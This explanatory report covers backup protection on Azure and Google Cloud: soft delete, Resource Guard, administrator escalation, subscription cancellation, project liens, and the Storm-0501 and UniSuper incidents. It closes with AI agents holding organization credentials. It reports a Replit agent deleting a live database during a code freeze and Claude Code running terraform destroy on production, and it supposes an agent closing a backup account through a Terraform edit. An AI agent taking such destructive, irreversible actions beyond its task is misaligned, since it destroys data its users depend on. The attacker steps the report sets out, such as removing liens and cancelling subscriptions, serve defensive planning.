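Soft delete keeps deleted backups for a time, during which staff can restore the data or resume backups. The period is 14 days by default, at no extra cost, and customers can extend it to 180 days. This gives staff a chance to recover backups that lack immutability, including the 150 older ones in the example above.

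Microsoft now enforces soft delete by default, a policy it calls "secure by default", but coverage is uneven. The table shows the coverage Microsoft described in May 2026.

| Vault type | Regions | Status | Can an administrator still turn soft delete off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Services vault | West Central US, East Asia, Australia East, North Europe, East US 2 | Generally available | No |
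| Recovery Services vault | All other public regions | Preview | Yes, with older tools |
| Backup vault | Australia East, West Central US, East Asia | Preview | Yes, with older tools |
| Backup vault | All other public regions | Not covered | Yes, in the Azure portal |

In the preview regions, the portal and current versions of Microsoft's tools do not let users disable soft delete. Older versions of the programming interface still do, and users can then delete backups immediately. An intruder can use an older version, so companies in these regions should not rely on the new default. Microsoft's security ratings classify "always-on" soft delete as irreversible, so a company can choose that state where it is available, or lock immutability instead.

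An administrator can change the soft-delete period at any time, and Azure applies the period in force on the day of deletion. If a vault's period is 60 days, an intruder could presumably cut it to 14 before deleting anything. Microsoft recommends more than 35 days, or the same period as the backup policy. A longer period helps after an accidental deletion, but a company planning for an attack should assume it has 14 days to notice the deletion.

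Soft delete also protects whole vaults. If someone uses the portal to delete a vault that contains only soft-deleted backups, the vault becomes soft-deleted and staff can recover it. Soft delete protects snapshots of virtual machines and disks less well, because users can delete them directly before the soft-delete period ends. It does not cover operational backups of blobs or file shares, or the log backups that let a company restore a SQL Server or SAP HANA database to an exact moment.

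### Resource Guard

Resource Guard is a separate Azure resource that a company links to its vaults to put chosen operations under a second administrator's control. Azure rejects a request for one of these operations unless the requester has the necessary role on both the Resource Guard and the vault.

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes an arrangement in which a backup administrator runs the vault and a security administrator owns the Resource Guard. To disable immutability, the backup administrator asks the security administrator for the Backup MUA Operator role on the Resource Guard. The security administrator grants it for a limited time, the command succeeds, and the role is then withdrawn. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* warns that a backup administrator who holds the role permanently can approve their own requests.

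| Operation | Does the Resource Guard cover it? |
|---|---|
| Turn off soft delete or other security features | Always |
| Remove the Resource Guard's own protection | Always |
| Stop backups and delete the existing ones | Unless the company excludes it |
| Shorten retention or back up less often | Unless the company excludes it |
| Stop backups but keep the existing ones | Unless the company excludes it |
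| Disable immutability | Unless the company excludes it |

An exclusion applies to every vault linked to the same Resource Guard. A company might exclude the fifth operation, stopping backups, because staff do it whenever they retire a machine. But locking a vault does not prevent someone from stopping backups or scheduling them less often, so the Resource Guard is most useful to a locked vault in those cases. The Resource Guard does not cover actions on production systems, so an intruder can still delete the machine that the backups protect.

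The Resource Guard must be in the same region as the vault, but it can be in the same subscription, another subscription or another tenant. Microsoft describes these options as least, medium and maximum isolation, respectively. Microsoft's highest security rating for a backup, "Excellent", requires a Resource Guard as well as irreversible immutability or soft delete. The published requirements for that rating do not include a location for the Resource Guard, although this determines whether it can stop a Global Administrator.

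### What a Global Administrator can do

A Global Administrator with no role in the backup subscription can still elevate their access and become its owner. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, they elevate their access by turning on one switch in the tenant's properties.

Many companies grant the Global Administrator role for a few hours at a time through Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, but any elevated access gained with the role remains after it ends, until someone removes it. Azure records the elevation in the Directory Activity log, not the standard activity log, so staff who watch only the backup subscription's log would miss it.

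The table shows what a Global Administrator who has become an owner of the backup subscription can do to each vault, assuming that the Resource Guard covers every operation listed above. The table does not include cancelling or transferring the subscription.

| Vault | Delete stored backups | Stop new backups through the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Not locked, no Resource Guard | Yes, after turning off immutability; soft delete may delay the loss | Yes |
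| Locked, no Resource Guard | Not while immutability lasts | Yes |
| Not locked, Resource Guard in the same tenant | Yes, after taking a role on the Resource Guard; soft delete may delay the loss | Yes, after taking a role on the Resource Guard |
| Not locked, Resource Guard in another tenant | No, unless the security administrator there agrees | No, unless the security administrator there agrees |
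| Locked, Resource Guard in another tenant | Not while immutability lasts | No, unless the security administrator there agrees |

A Resource Guard in another subscription of the same tenant protects against a rogue backup administrator, but a Global Administrator can become an owner of that subscription. Microsoft therefore recommends putting the Resource Guard in a different tenant. The second tenant also has Global Administrators, so different people should run it.

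None of these vaults prevents a loss of access. An intruder with the owner role can remove everyone else's roles on the backup subscription, and staff could not restore anything until someone gave the roles back. If the intruder also controls the tenant's logins, the company has to recover the tenant first.

Encryption keys are another weak point. By default, Azure Backup encrypts vaults with keys Microsoft manages, which customers cannot delete. A company that chooses its own key keeps it in Azure Key Vault, where an owner can delete it. Key Vault normally keeps deleted keys for 90 days, and an option called purge protection prevents anyone from erasing them sooner. The Resource Guard can cover changes to the vault's encryption settings, but Microsoft does not list deleting the key among the operations the guard covers. Companies with their own keys should therefore turn on purge protection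 before locking the vault.

### Storm-0501

*Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (Microsoft, August 2025) describes an attack by an intruder who had obtained this level of access. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a group that attacks organizations for money. In 2021 it used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, against US school districts, and it later moved on to healthcare. By the time of the attack in the report, the group had largely replaced ransomware with using ordinary cloud commands to steal data and then delete the originals and the backups.

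The victim was a large company with several subsidiaries, separate Azure tenants and gaps in its security monitoring. The group already controlled part of the company's internal network. In one tenant, the group tried to sign in as several privileged users but failed because the company required a second authentication factor. In another, it found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no particular person and had no second factor registered. It took over that account, elevated its access and made itself an owner of every subscription it could reach.

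The group copied the company's data to its own systems and began deleting the originals in bulk. It deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, storage accounts and the groupings a Recovery Services vault uses to protect machines. Storage accounts were the main target in all of the group's Azure attacks that Microsoft has investigated.

Some deletions failed at first because of immutability policies on storage and resource locks, which are Azure settings that block deletion. The group then removed many of these protections and continued deleting. Resource locks would not have protected the vaults either. Microsoft says a delete lock on a vault's resource group prevents anyone from deleting the backups in the vault, but an owner can remove the lock first.

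Some immutability policies stopped the group from deleting the storage they protected, so the group encrypted that storage with a new key and then deleted the key. Key Vault's soft delete undermined this attempt, since by default a company has 90 days to recover a deleted key. The group then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

Microsoft does not say whether the company had locked any backup vaults, how much data it recovered or whether it paid. Its account is therefore better evidence about storage than about vaults. It shows that the group looked for each protection and removed the ones that an owner was allowed to remove. An owner can also turn off immutability on a vault that is not locked. A locked vault should behave more like the storage that survived. Microsoft does not mention anyone cancelling a subscription, which works around the lock.

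### When someone cancels the backup subscription

When an AWS account is closed, AWS deletes even a locked vault after 90 days. The nearest Azure equivalent is cancelling a subscription, which an owner can do for every subscription type listed in Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*. A Global Administrator can therefore elevate their access, become an owner and cancel the backup subscription without touching the vault. Microsoft does not list cancellation among the operations that a Resource Guard covers.

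| Time after cancellation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Billing stops, Azure disables the subscription's services and storage becomes read-only |
| 7 days | The portal offers a button to delete the subscription |
| 30 days | Microsoft may start to delete data permanently |
| 90 days | Microsoft deletes the subscription automatically |

For the second row, Microsoft also gives a figure of 15 minutes on the same page, so the button may appear much sooner. But it works only if the subscription contains no resources. According to Microsoft's *Delete an Azure Backup Recovery Services vault*, a vault that contains backup data cannot be deleted, so a locked vault should prevent an intruder from using the button until its backups expire. Microsoft does not say that the automatic deletion at 90 days requires an empty subscription, so a locked vault may not prevent it.

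Microsoft does not say directly in its documentation whether immutability survives the deletion of a subscription, and some of its guidance conflicts. In a best-practices guide for Azure's China regions, Microsoft says that a locked vault prevents cancellation, because customers must first delete all resources and the lock makes this impossible. But on the cancellation page, Microsoft recommends deleting resources first and does not require it. Customers must delete them first only if they delete the subscription manually.

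In *Azure Locked Immutable Recovery Services Vaults. What changes are possible ?*, a customer, Mawson, asked what happens to a locked vault if the subscription is terminated before the backups' retention period ends. A Microsoft staff member replied that Microsoft would delete the vault and its backups after 30 to 90 days, regardless of retention. Other staff have confirmed the 90-day limit for subscriptions in general, in answers to Kavitilaka, in *Delete subscription*, and Surabhi T.G (2025), in *Issues with Billing*.

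The most likely explanation is that the best-practices guide confuses cancellation with manual deletion. If so, a locked vault delays an intruder who tries to delete the subscription by hand but does not stop the automatic deletion. However, a forum answer is weaker evidence than documentation, and Azure may have changed since. A company can test this by putting a small locked vault with a short retention period in a test subscription and trying to cancel the subscription. Until then, it should plan on losing everything in a cancelled subscription as early as day 30, whereas AWS customers have a firm 90 days.

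The company can reactivate a pay-as-you-go subscription in the portal. For other types, it has to contact support within 90 days of cancellation. The backups probably cannot be restored in the meantime, since Azure disables the subscription's services. Customers can also ask Microsoft Support to delete a subscription sooner, which leaves them only seven days to reactivate it. Microsoft does not say whether support would do this for a subscription that contains a locked vault. A company could ask its Microsoft representative how support would check such a request.

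Some companies buy Azure through a partner, a reseller that manages their subscriptions. The partner can suspend or cancel a subscription at the customer's request, or for fraud or unpaid bills. Its staff and systems therefore have some power over the vault, even if they hold no role in it.

Microsoft's cancellation page gives no separate timetable for subscriptions that go unpaid. If non-payment ends in cancellation, the same 30 to 90 days would presumably apply. An intruder who can change the company's payment details could start this process less noticeably than by cancelling the subscription, but it would take longer.

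### Moving the subscription to another tenant

An intruder could also try to move the backup subscription into a tenant they control. Microsoft allows such transfers for purposes such as selling part of a business. The person making the transfer needs an account in both tenants, ownership of the billing account and an Owner role assigned to them directly. A Global Administrator can give themselves the Owner role but not billing ownership, which is a good reason to keep billing ownership with someone else. Azure does not support these transfers for subscriptions bought through its Cloud Solution Provider program.

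The transfer permanently deletes every role assignment in the subscription, and at first only the user who accepted it can manage the resources. Microsoft warns that customers cannot undo a transfer. The company's staff would immediately lose access to the vault, and the new tenant's administrators could cancel the subscription at any time. Some older credentials, such as storage account access keys, keep working until someone changes them.

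Whether the vault works after a transfer depends on its type. Microsoft says that a subscription containing a Recovery Services vault can move to another tenant, but one containing a Backup vault cannot. Elsewhere, though, it refers customers to the same transfer instructions for moving a Backup vault to another tenant. Microsoft does not say whether Azure would reject the transfer or leave the vault unusable afterward.

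If a Recovery Services vault uses the company's own encryption key, someone has to set up the vault's identity and key again in the new tenant, or backups and restores will fail. Microsoft also warns that moving a key vault that other resources depend on can make their data unrecoverable.

Microsoft does not say whether a vault's immutability lock survives the transfer of its subscription to another tenant. Microsoft's list of items affected by a transfer includes resource locks and Azure policies, which administrators have to recreate, but not vault immutability. The lock is a setting on the vault, so it probably stays in force, and an intruder would still have to cancel the subscription or wait for the backups to expire. A company can use a subscription policy to block transfers out of its tenant. That should stop an ordinary subscription owner, but companies should assume that a Global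 Administrator can change the policy.

### Restoring and copying across tenants

Azure Backup can restore virtual machines to a different subscription, which helps if an intruder has damaged the production subscription. But Microsoft limits this to subscriptions in the same tenant, so a company that has lost control of its tenant cannot restore from the vault into a clean tenant. An AWS customer can do the equivalent by combining an air-gapped vault with an approval team in a recovery organization.

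Microsoft documents no way to copy a vault's backups to another tenant. A vault can move to a different subscription, but only within the same tenant, according to Microsoft's *Move a Recovery Services vault across Azure subscriptions and resource groups*. Transferring the whole subscription moves the vault to another tenant without creating a second copy.

To keep a copy in another tenant, a company has to restore the data and then send it there with other tools. Microsoft suggests moving backups to a company's own data center in a similar way, by restoring them to Azure storage and exporting the data from there. Each export needs enough space for a full restored copy, and the company has to export the data while it still controls the original tenant.

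## Google Cloud: organization administrators, projects and backup vaults

On Google Cloud, an organization administrator can take control of the project that holds a company's backups and shut it down. The company then has 30 days to reverse the shutdown, compared with 90 days after closing an AWS account. Google does not say whether locked backups remain after their project is deleted.

### How a vault enforces retention

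Google's Backup and DR Service stores backups of virtual servers, disks, file shares and databases in backup vaults. According to Google Cloud, when the service first backs up a resource, such as a server, it creates a data source for that resource in the vault and puts all of the resource's backups under it. The backup data stays in a project that Google manages.

A vault's minimum enforced retention can be as long as 99 years, though the limit is lower for some databases, such as 10 years for Cloud SQL. Google says it cannot itself delete a backup before that period ends.

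An administrator can lower a vault's minimum retention period unless the company has locked it, but Google Cloud applies the change only to backups created afterward. If an intruder lowers the minimum from 35 days to 1 day in a vault holding 35 daily backups, all 35 stay protected until their original dates. On AWS, by contrast, an intruder who removes a governance lock can delete everything in the vault at once.

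The lock on a Google vault therefore mainly protects future backups. Without it, the intruder in this example could wait 35 days and then delete every backup except the newest. Someone with permission can remove the lock before it takes effect.

Anyone allowed to update a locked vault can still raise the minimum retention period, and nobody can lower it again. Google normally rejects a minimum longer than the retention period in a backup plan created in its web console, but the `force_update` option in Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files, overrides that check. An intruder could raise the minimum to 99 years, and the company would presumably have to pay to store new backups for that long.

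A backup plan can also keep backups for longer than the vault's enforced minimum. If that minimum is 3 days and the plan keeps backups for 7, an authorized user can delete each backup during its last 4 days. Google Cloud's *Backup and DR release notes* (2026) describe a setting, added in October 2025, that enforces the plan's full retention period. The company has to choose it when creating the vault.

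Google Cloud's default backup plan keeps daily backups for 14 days but makes them immutable only for the first day, according to *Protect new resources using the default backup plan*. An intruder with permission to delete backups could therefore remove about 13 of the 14. A company that relies on the default plan should check how long its backups are immutable before it assumes that a vault protects them.

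### What the force-delete options override

Google Cloud's *gcloud backup-dr backup-vaults delete* describes two override flags for deleting a vault. One lets a user delete a vault that contains no backups but still has empty data sources, and the other allows deletion when a backup plan still refers to the vault. Neither flag overrides enforced retention.

Google Cloud says that the API's `force` parameter deletes a vault along with any data sources in it, and backups are stored under data sources. But Google also says that nobody can delete a backup before its enforced retention ends, and it marks a vault as deletable only when the vault contains no backups. A forced deletion should therefore fail while the vault holds protected backups.

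The flag for backup plans could still interrupt new backups. If someone deletes a new, empty vault, the plan that refers to it has nowhere to store its first backup.

### Where staff can restore a backup

Each vault has an access restriction that limits where its backups can come from and where staff can restore them. The company chooses one of four settings when it creates the vault and can't change the setting later.

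| Setting | Backups and restores allowed |
|---|---|
| Current project | Only within the vault's project |
| Current organization (default) | Only within the vault's organization |
| Current organization, with an exception for backup appliances | Within the organization, except for systems backed up through an appliance, which have no such limit |
| Unrestricted | To and from any project or organization |

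A backup appliance is a server that runs Google's backup software for systems such as Oracle databases and VMware virtual machines.

The default setting makes theft harder because an intruder cannot restore the company's data directly into an outside organization. It also prevents the company from restoring into a clean organization of its own after losing control of the original one. A company that wants to be able to do this needs a vault with unrestricted access, and has to choose that setting before it stores anything there.

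A second organization has no independent right to the backups in a vault, even an unrestricted one. The vault's permissions remain in the original organization, where an organization administrator can revoke them. An AWS approval team in a recovery organization protects a company better against this, because an intruder in production cannot withdraw access that the team has approved.

### Backups that depend on a production key

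By default, Google manages the keys that encrypt backups, but a company can use its own. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) with Backup and DR*, backups of whole virtual servers, Filestore file shares and AlloyDB databases can use the vault's key, while backups of individual disks and Cloud SQL databases use the key of the original resource.

Disk and Cloud SQL backups are therefore more exposed. If the original resource's key is in production, destroying it makes the backups unreadable, even when the vault is locked and in a separate project. AWS avoids this for cross-account copies of disks by encrypting them with the destination vault's key. A Google Cloud customer can reduce the risk by backing up the whole server to a vault with its own key, or by keeping the disk's key in a project that production administrators cannot control.

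An intruder can also block access to backups without changing the key itself. Backup and DR uses the key through a service agent, an identity that Google manages. If someone revokes the agent's permission to use the key, the service can neither restore existing backups nor create new ones. Google says existing backups stay restorable as long as the agent has access, so granting the permission again should make them restorable.

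Ordinary backups between projects have the same kind of dependence. The vault's service agent needs a role in the production project to back up a virtual server there, so an administrator of that project could remove the role and interrupt new backups without any access to the vault.

### Organization administrators and super admins

The Organization Administrator role has fewer direct powers than its name suggests. According to Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM*, someone with the role can change access policies throughout the organization but can only view organization policies, the central rules for how projects may use Google's services. The role does not include permission to delete projects.

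An organization administrator can change access policies, and Google warns that a user with this power can grant all other permissions. To lower a vault's minimum retention, for example, the administrator can first take the Backup and DR Backup Vault Admin role on the backup project. This extra step changes an access policy, and Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* recommends an alert for any such change.

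The same person can use the Organization Policy Administrator role to change organization policies. Google Cloud recommends using these policies to require immutable vaults in every project, and its *Custom organization policy integration* lists vaults, backup plans and individual backups among the resources the policies can restrict. Removing such a requirement should not shorten the retention already enforced on stored backups, but it would let staff create weaker vaults. An intruder could also write a policy that blocks new backup plans, leaving new systems unprotected.

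A super admin, who runs the company's Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, has even more power. Google Cloud says super admins can assign themselves any role in the organization, so organization administrators cannot keep them out by removing their cloud roles. A super admin can also use Workspace's domain-wide delegation feature to impersonate any user in the account. Google advises companies to have as few super admins as possible and to discourage everyday use of their logins.

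People outside the cloud team may be able to obtain similar powers. If staff sign in through an external identity provider, whoever controls that provider could sign in as an organization administrator. They could not sign in as a super admin this way, because super admins are exempt from single sign-on. However, Google warns that someone who can add domain name system (DNS) records for the company's domain might be able to reset a super admin's password. A company's DNS administrators therefore need as much vetting as the people who run its cloud.

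All of these powers end at the organization's boundary. An organization administrator cannot open resources in another organization unless someone there grants access.

### Shutting down the project that owns the vault

One command shuts down a project, and the person running it needs no role in the backup service. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* describes what happens after the shutdown.

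| Time after shutdown | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The project becomes unusable, Google disconnects billing and sends a notification email |
| 7 days | Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, may already have deleted files |
| Up to 30 days | A project owner can restore the project |
| After 30 days | Google permanently deletes the project and all its resources |

The notification goes to the person who shut down the project and to the company's technical contacts. The Organization Administrator role includes permission to delete those contacts, so an intruder with that role could remove them first and be the only person to receive the email.

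Restoring the project requires the permission `resourcemanager.projects.undelete`, which an intruder in charge of the organization could take away from staff. Whoever restores it also has to reconnect billing by hand, and services can take up to 36 hours to resume. A company should not leave this until day 29, especially if it first has to recover its organization from the intruder.

A vault in a separate project survives if the production project is shut down, but Google also supports a decentralized arrangement in which each team keeps a vault in the same project as its systems. Shutting down that project would start the 30-day period before deletion for both production and its backups.

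### Does enforced retention outlast the project?

Google's statements leave unclear whether deleting a project also deletes vault backups that are still under enforced retention. Google says that nobody, including Google, can manually delete a backup during that retention. It also says that it permanently deletes a project and all its resources after 30 days, and lists no exception for vaults. In its vault instructions, it tells customers to delete all backups and vaults before deleting a project, but doesn't say what happens if they don't.

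Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* explains that Oracle databases remain during the recovery period and that the customer keeps paying for them. Google gives no comparable explanation for backup vaults.

The backups are most likely lost with the project. Google recommends a lien, which blocks project deletion, so that the vaults "remain intact" if an intruder takes over a powerful account. That advice would make little sense if enforced retention already kept them safe. The promise about manual deletion could still be accurate, because shutting down a project does not involve a request to delete any particular backup. AWS's rule for closed accounts works similarly.

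A company should therefore assume it will lose a locked vault after 30 days, even if the vault's minimum retention is 99 years. It might have less time, since Google warns that some services delete data sooner and does not say whether Backup and DR is one of them. Even if Google kept the data longer, the company could not restore the project it used to manage the vault.

A super admin can also delete the entire organization. According to Google Cloud's *Delete an organization*, the company must first delete every project and folder. The super admin must then cancel the company's paid subscriptions and delete its Workspace or Cloud Identity account.

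Deleting the organization's Google Account could make the 30-day recovery period useless. Google Workspace's *Delete your organization's Google Account* states that nobody can restore the user accounts afterward, which would include the project owners' accounts. Google does not explain whether a super admin must wait 30 days after shutting down the projects before deleting the account.

### Project liens

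A lien is a marker that blocks a project's deletion until someone removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* says that anyone with the Project Lien Modifier role can place one. The basic Owner role includes the same permission, which also lets a user remove liens.

Google now places some liens itself. In August 2026, it announced that from November 1 it would automatically put one on any project containing a vault with backups under enforced retention. This should give companies that had never heard of liens some protection against accidents. For example, if a script for removing unused projects includes the backup project by mistake, the shutdown will fail. Google did not say in the announcement whether it replaces a lien that someone removes.

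The automatic lien is weaker against an intruder. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* warns that a project owner can remove a lien and then delete the project. It recommends using Privileged Access Manager, a Google service that grants roles for a limited time, to require a second person's approval.

To set this up, the company removes lien permissions from all permanent roles, which includes replacing the Owner role with a narrower one. It then creates a role that can only change liens. Someone who needs to remove a lien requests the role and gives a reason, and a member of the security team approves the request. The access expires after a set time, such as an hour.

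An organization administrator can bypass the approval by assigning themselves the permanent Project Lien Modifier role. Suppose an intruder has taken over an organization administrator's login and the backup project has a lien. The intruder would need to:

1. Take the Project Lien Modifier and Project Deleter roles on the project.
2. Find the lien and remove it.
3. Shut down the project.

This would probably take a few minutes. The lien slows the intruder down and adds entries to the logs, but it does not extend the 30-day period, which begins at the shutdown. A lien works much better against a project owner whose permissions the company has already reduced.

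### What a lien leaves open

A lien can block only project deletion. The table lists other actions that an organization administrator can perform after taking the necessary roles.

| Action | Effect on stored backups | Effect on new backups |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the vault's minimum retention, if not locked | None | Shorter protection |
| Delete backups whose enforced retention has ended | Permanent loss | None |
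| Disable a customer-managed key | Unreadable until someone enables it | Should fail |
| Remove staff from the backup project | Staff cannot restore until they regain access | None |
| Disconnect billing | Uncertain, possible loss | Should stop |
| Move the project to another organization | Another organization's administrators control them | May stop |

Billing is the least certain of these. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi asked on a Google forum why a project's virtual servers had disappeared after a billing suspension. Someone replied that closing a billing account stops all billable services in every project that uses it, and that some resources might be deleted and might not be fully recoverable. The reply did not mention backup vaults, so a company should treat a loss of billing as an emergency even if its backups are under enforced retention.

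Companies often pay for many projects through one billing account. Someone who closes that account could stop services in both the production and backup projects without shutting down either project. People who control billing therefore need close supervision, even if they have no role in the backup service.

According to Google Cloud, moving the project requires Project IAM Admin on the project, Project Mover on the folder or organization above it and, if the project goes to the top of another organization, Project Creator there. An organization administrator can grant the first two roles, and an intruder with their own organization can grant the third there. Enforced retention should continue after the move because it belongs to the vault, but the new organization's administrators could then shut down the project.

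A vault can be restricted to its current organization, but Google does not say which organization counts as "current" after a move. If it is the new organization, the intruder could restore the company's backups there, and the company could not restore them to production.

### UniSuper, May 2024

In May 2024, Google itself mistakenly deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. The private cloud was UniSuper's installation on Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service for companies that use VMware's virtual machines, and it ran many of the fund's systems.

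In a joint statement with Google on May 8, UniSuper (2024) said that a configuration mistake had led to the deletion of its private cloud subscription. The fund had kept duplicates in two geographies to protect against an outage, but the deletion removed both. Backups with "an additional service provider" reduced the data loss and helped with the recovery of hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

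Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (May 24, 2024) explains the mistake. In early 2023, Google staff left one field blank when they used an internal tool to set up the private cloud. The tool filled in a default term of one year, which nobody at Google knew about. When the year ended, Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent deletion warnings only when a customer requested the deletion.

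Google said the private cloud had covered two zones, which are separate groups of data centers within one region. UniSuper had described them as "two geographies", and later added a note to its statement saying that Google's account clarified it. Either way, both duplicates were lost because they were part of one private cloud, which the system deleted entirely. Storage in several AWS regions had not helped Code Spaces either.

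The backups in Cloud Storage survived, although they were in the same region as the deleted systems, because they were in a different service that the automatic deletion did not reach. UniSuper's other private clouds were in the same service as the deleted one but also survived, because the faulty setting did not apply to them.

Google said these backups and third-party backup software helped the recovery, but did not mention copies stored with another provider. The two descriptions may refer to the same backups. If so, the case supports keeping copies in a separate service, but not necessarily outside Google.

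The recovery took several days of round-the-clock work. According to FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage*, the fund's systems were running again by May 13, except for its retirement calculators.

Google said it had stopped using the internal tool, checked its other private clouds for the same problem and corrected the behavior that caused the deletion. A lien would not have prevented this deletion, because the project stayed open. Removing permissions from administrators would not have helped either, since no customer login was involved.

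An organization-level administrator could do more damage than this error did. Google does not say which project held UniSuper's storage backups. If they were in the same project as the private cloud, shutting down that project would have disabled both, and Cloud Storage might have deleted the backups after only 7 days. Backups in a separate project would have survived that shutdown, but an organization administrator could have shut down the second project too.

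## AI agents with organization-level credentials

Google's own automation carried out the deletion at UniSuper, with no attacker involved. Companies now run AI agents that can make mistakes on the same scale. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and runs a series of commands to finish a task described in ordinary language. An agent with organization-level credentials can close the account that holds the backups or change the policies that apply to it, just as a human administrator can.

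### How an agent gets the credentials

An AI agent usually gets an organization administrator's power through a login or tool that it uses for other work. Few companies would grant it that power deliberately.

An agent on an engineer's laptop normally uses the credentials already there. In April 2026, AWS warned that developers often let coding assistants use their own administrator logins, or even production roles. Engineers have such broad permissions because the company trusts them to recognize a production system and leave it alone. If an engineer signs in to the management account and starts an agent with the same login, the agent can run any command the engineer can.

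Agents can also reach a cloud through tool servers, which turn an agent's requests into the provider's commands. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In March 2026, AWS said the AWS MCP Server could call more than 15,000 AWS APIs. The server uses the credentials of whoever connects to it, so an agent gets organization-level power only if those credentials grant it.

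Pipelines are easier to overlook than direct logins. Many companies use Terraform or a similar tool to set up their accounts, networks and servers from text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A pipeline runs the tool automatically, for example whenever someone changes a file. *What is the proper pattern for AWS Account management with AWS Organizations?*, a question on the forum of Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, describes a pipeline that runs regularly to create accounts and check for differences from the files. Such a pipeline needs credentials for the management account. An agent that can edit the files therefore has much of the management account's power, even without an AWS login, if its edits pass review.

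Pipelines can also have power inside member accounts. Gruntwork, which sells Terraform tools, tells customers who are closing an account to keep the roles its pipelines use there, because the pipelines need those roles to destroy the account's resources.

Cloud providers have also built operations agents. SecurityWeek reported that AWS announced a public preview of AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025. Security Point Break (2025) describes a demonstration in which the agent traced a broken database connection to an access policy change and found the deployment that introduced it. The agent can also propose a fix. Such an agent needs little more than read permission if people apply the fixes, but if a pipeline applies them, the pipeline's permissions matter more than the agent's.

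### Closing an account by editing a Terraform file

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. If someone deletes an account's entry from the configuration, the account is still listed in the state file, so Terraform plans to destroy it on its next run. For an AWS account, the `close_on_deletion` setting determines what "destroy" does.

Terraform's AWS plug-in added the setting in version 4.9.0 and leaves it off by default, according to Classmethod's Japanese guide, *TerraformでAWSアカウントを作るのは簡単だけど削除はひと手間かかったのは昔の話*. Pulumi (2025) documents the same setting in its own infrastructure-as-code tool and notes that AWS's closure quota still applies.

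| | Setting off (default) | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| What Terraform asks AWS to do | Remove the account from the organization | Close the account |
| Account needs its own payment details first | Yes | No |
| Account afterward | Open and standalone | Closed |
| Stored backups | Remain | Deleted after 90 days unless someone reopens the account |

The more destructive option is also the one less likely to fail, because a typical member account has no payment details of its own.

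Suppose a company lists all its AWS accounts in a Terraform file and has turned the setting on for each, so that staff can retire old accounts easily. An engineer asks an agent to remove unused accounts. AWS suggests identifying such accounts by looking for ones that have cost less than $100 a month for three months and have few sign-ins. A small company's backup account could fit both descriptions. AWS also tells customers to check with the people responsible for each account, but an agent that works only from bills and logs could list the backup account for removal.

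The agent deletes three entries from the file, including the one for the backup account, and Terraform produces a plan to destroy three accounts. The plan shows "destroy" whether the setting is on or off, so a reviewer has to check the setting to know whether the backups are at risk. If the reviewer approves the plan, or if the pipeline applies plans without review, Terraform sends AWS requests to close all three accounts and the 90 days begin. If someone then put the backup account's entry back in the file, Terraform would try to create a new, empty account instead of reopening the old one.

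An edit can have this effect without mentioning accounts. *Avoid Destroying AWS Organization Account*, another question on HashiCorp's forum, describes a company that uses Terraform to create a sandbox account for every user in a list. If staff delete a departing colleague from the list, Terraform plans to destroy that person's account. The company knew this and wanted a way to keep the accounts. An agent given a one-line instruction to remove a user might not check what else depends on the list.

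A company can avoid this by leaving the setting off for its backup account, or by keeping that account out of any file that a shared pipeline applies. With the setting off, a mistaken edit could at worst remove the account from the organization, and the account would still hold its backups.

### How an agent differs from a human administrator

A tired engineer could delete the same entry, but some safeguards depend on a person being present. According to AWS, a user who closes a member account in the web console has to read its guidance on closure and type in the account number. The `CloseAccount` command requires no confirmation. Engineers who use the command line also skip this step, but agents nearly always use commands.

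An agent's speed leaves less time for anyone to step in. A 2022 AWS sample shows an account closure that finished about one second after the request, though *close-account* says to allow a few minutes. AWS's limits on closure requests would slow an agent down a little, but other changes, such as turning off service control policies (SCPs) for the whole organization, take a single command.

An agent can also be wrong about which system it is changing. A customer of the hosting company Railway lost a database this way. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between production and staging, a copy used for testing, even when an API treats them alike, but that agents often don't. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on. Railway had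 an interest in emphasizing the agent's role because its own API had allowed the deletion, but cases at other companies fit the description.

Locks and waiting periods apply equally to people and agents. Recovery should be easier after an agent's mistake than after an attack like Storm-0501's, because the company still controls its management account.

### Deletions by coding agents in 2025 and 2026

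In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", but the agent still had access to change the database. Lemkin later recovered the data.

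*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Alexey Grigorev published as alexeyondata, describes a February 2026 case involving Terraform. Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

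Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and started to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer, and the agent replaced the current one with it. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates individually, it switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, and that file now described production.

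The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automated snapshots, because the request specified deleting them with the database. Fortune (2026) likewise traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one recovered table had 1,943,200 rows.

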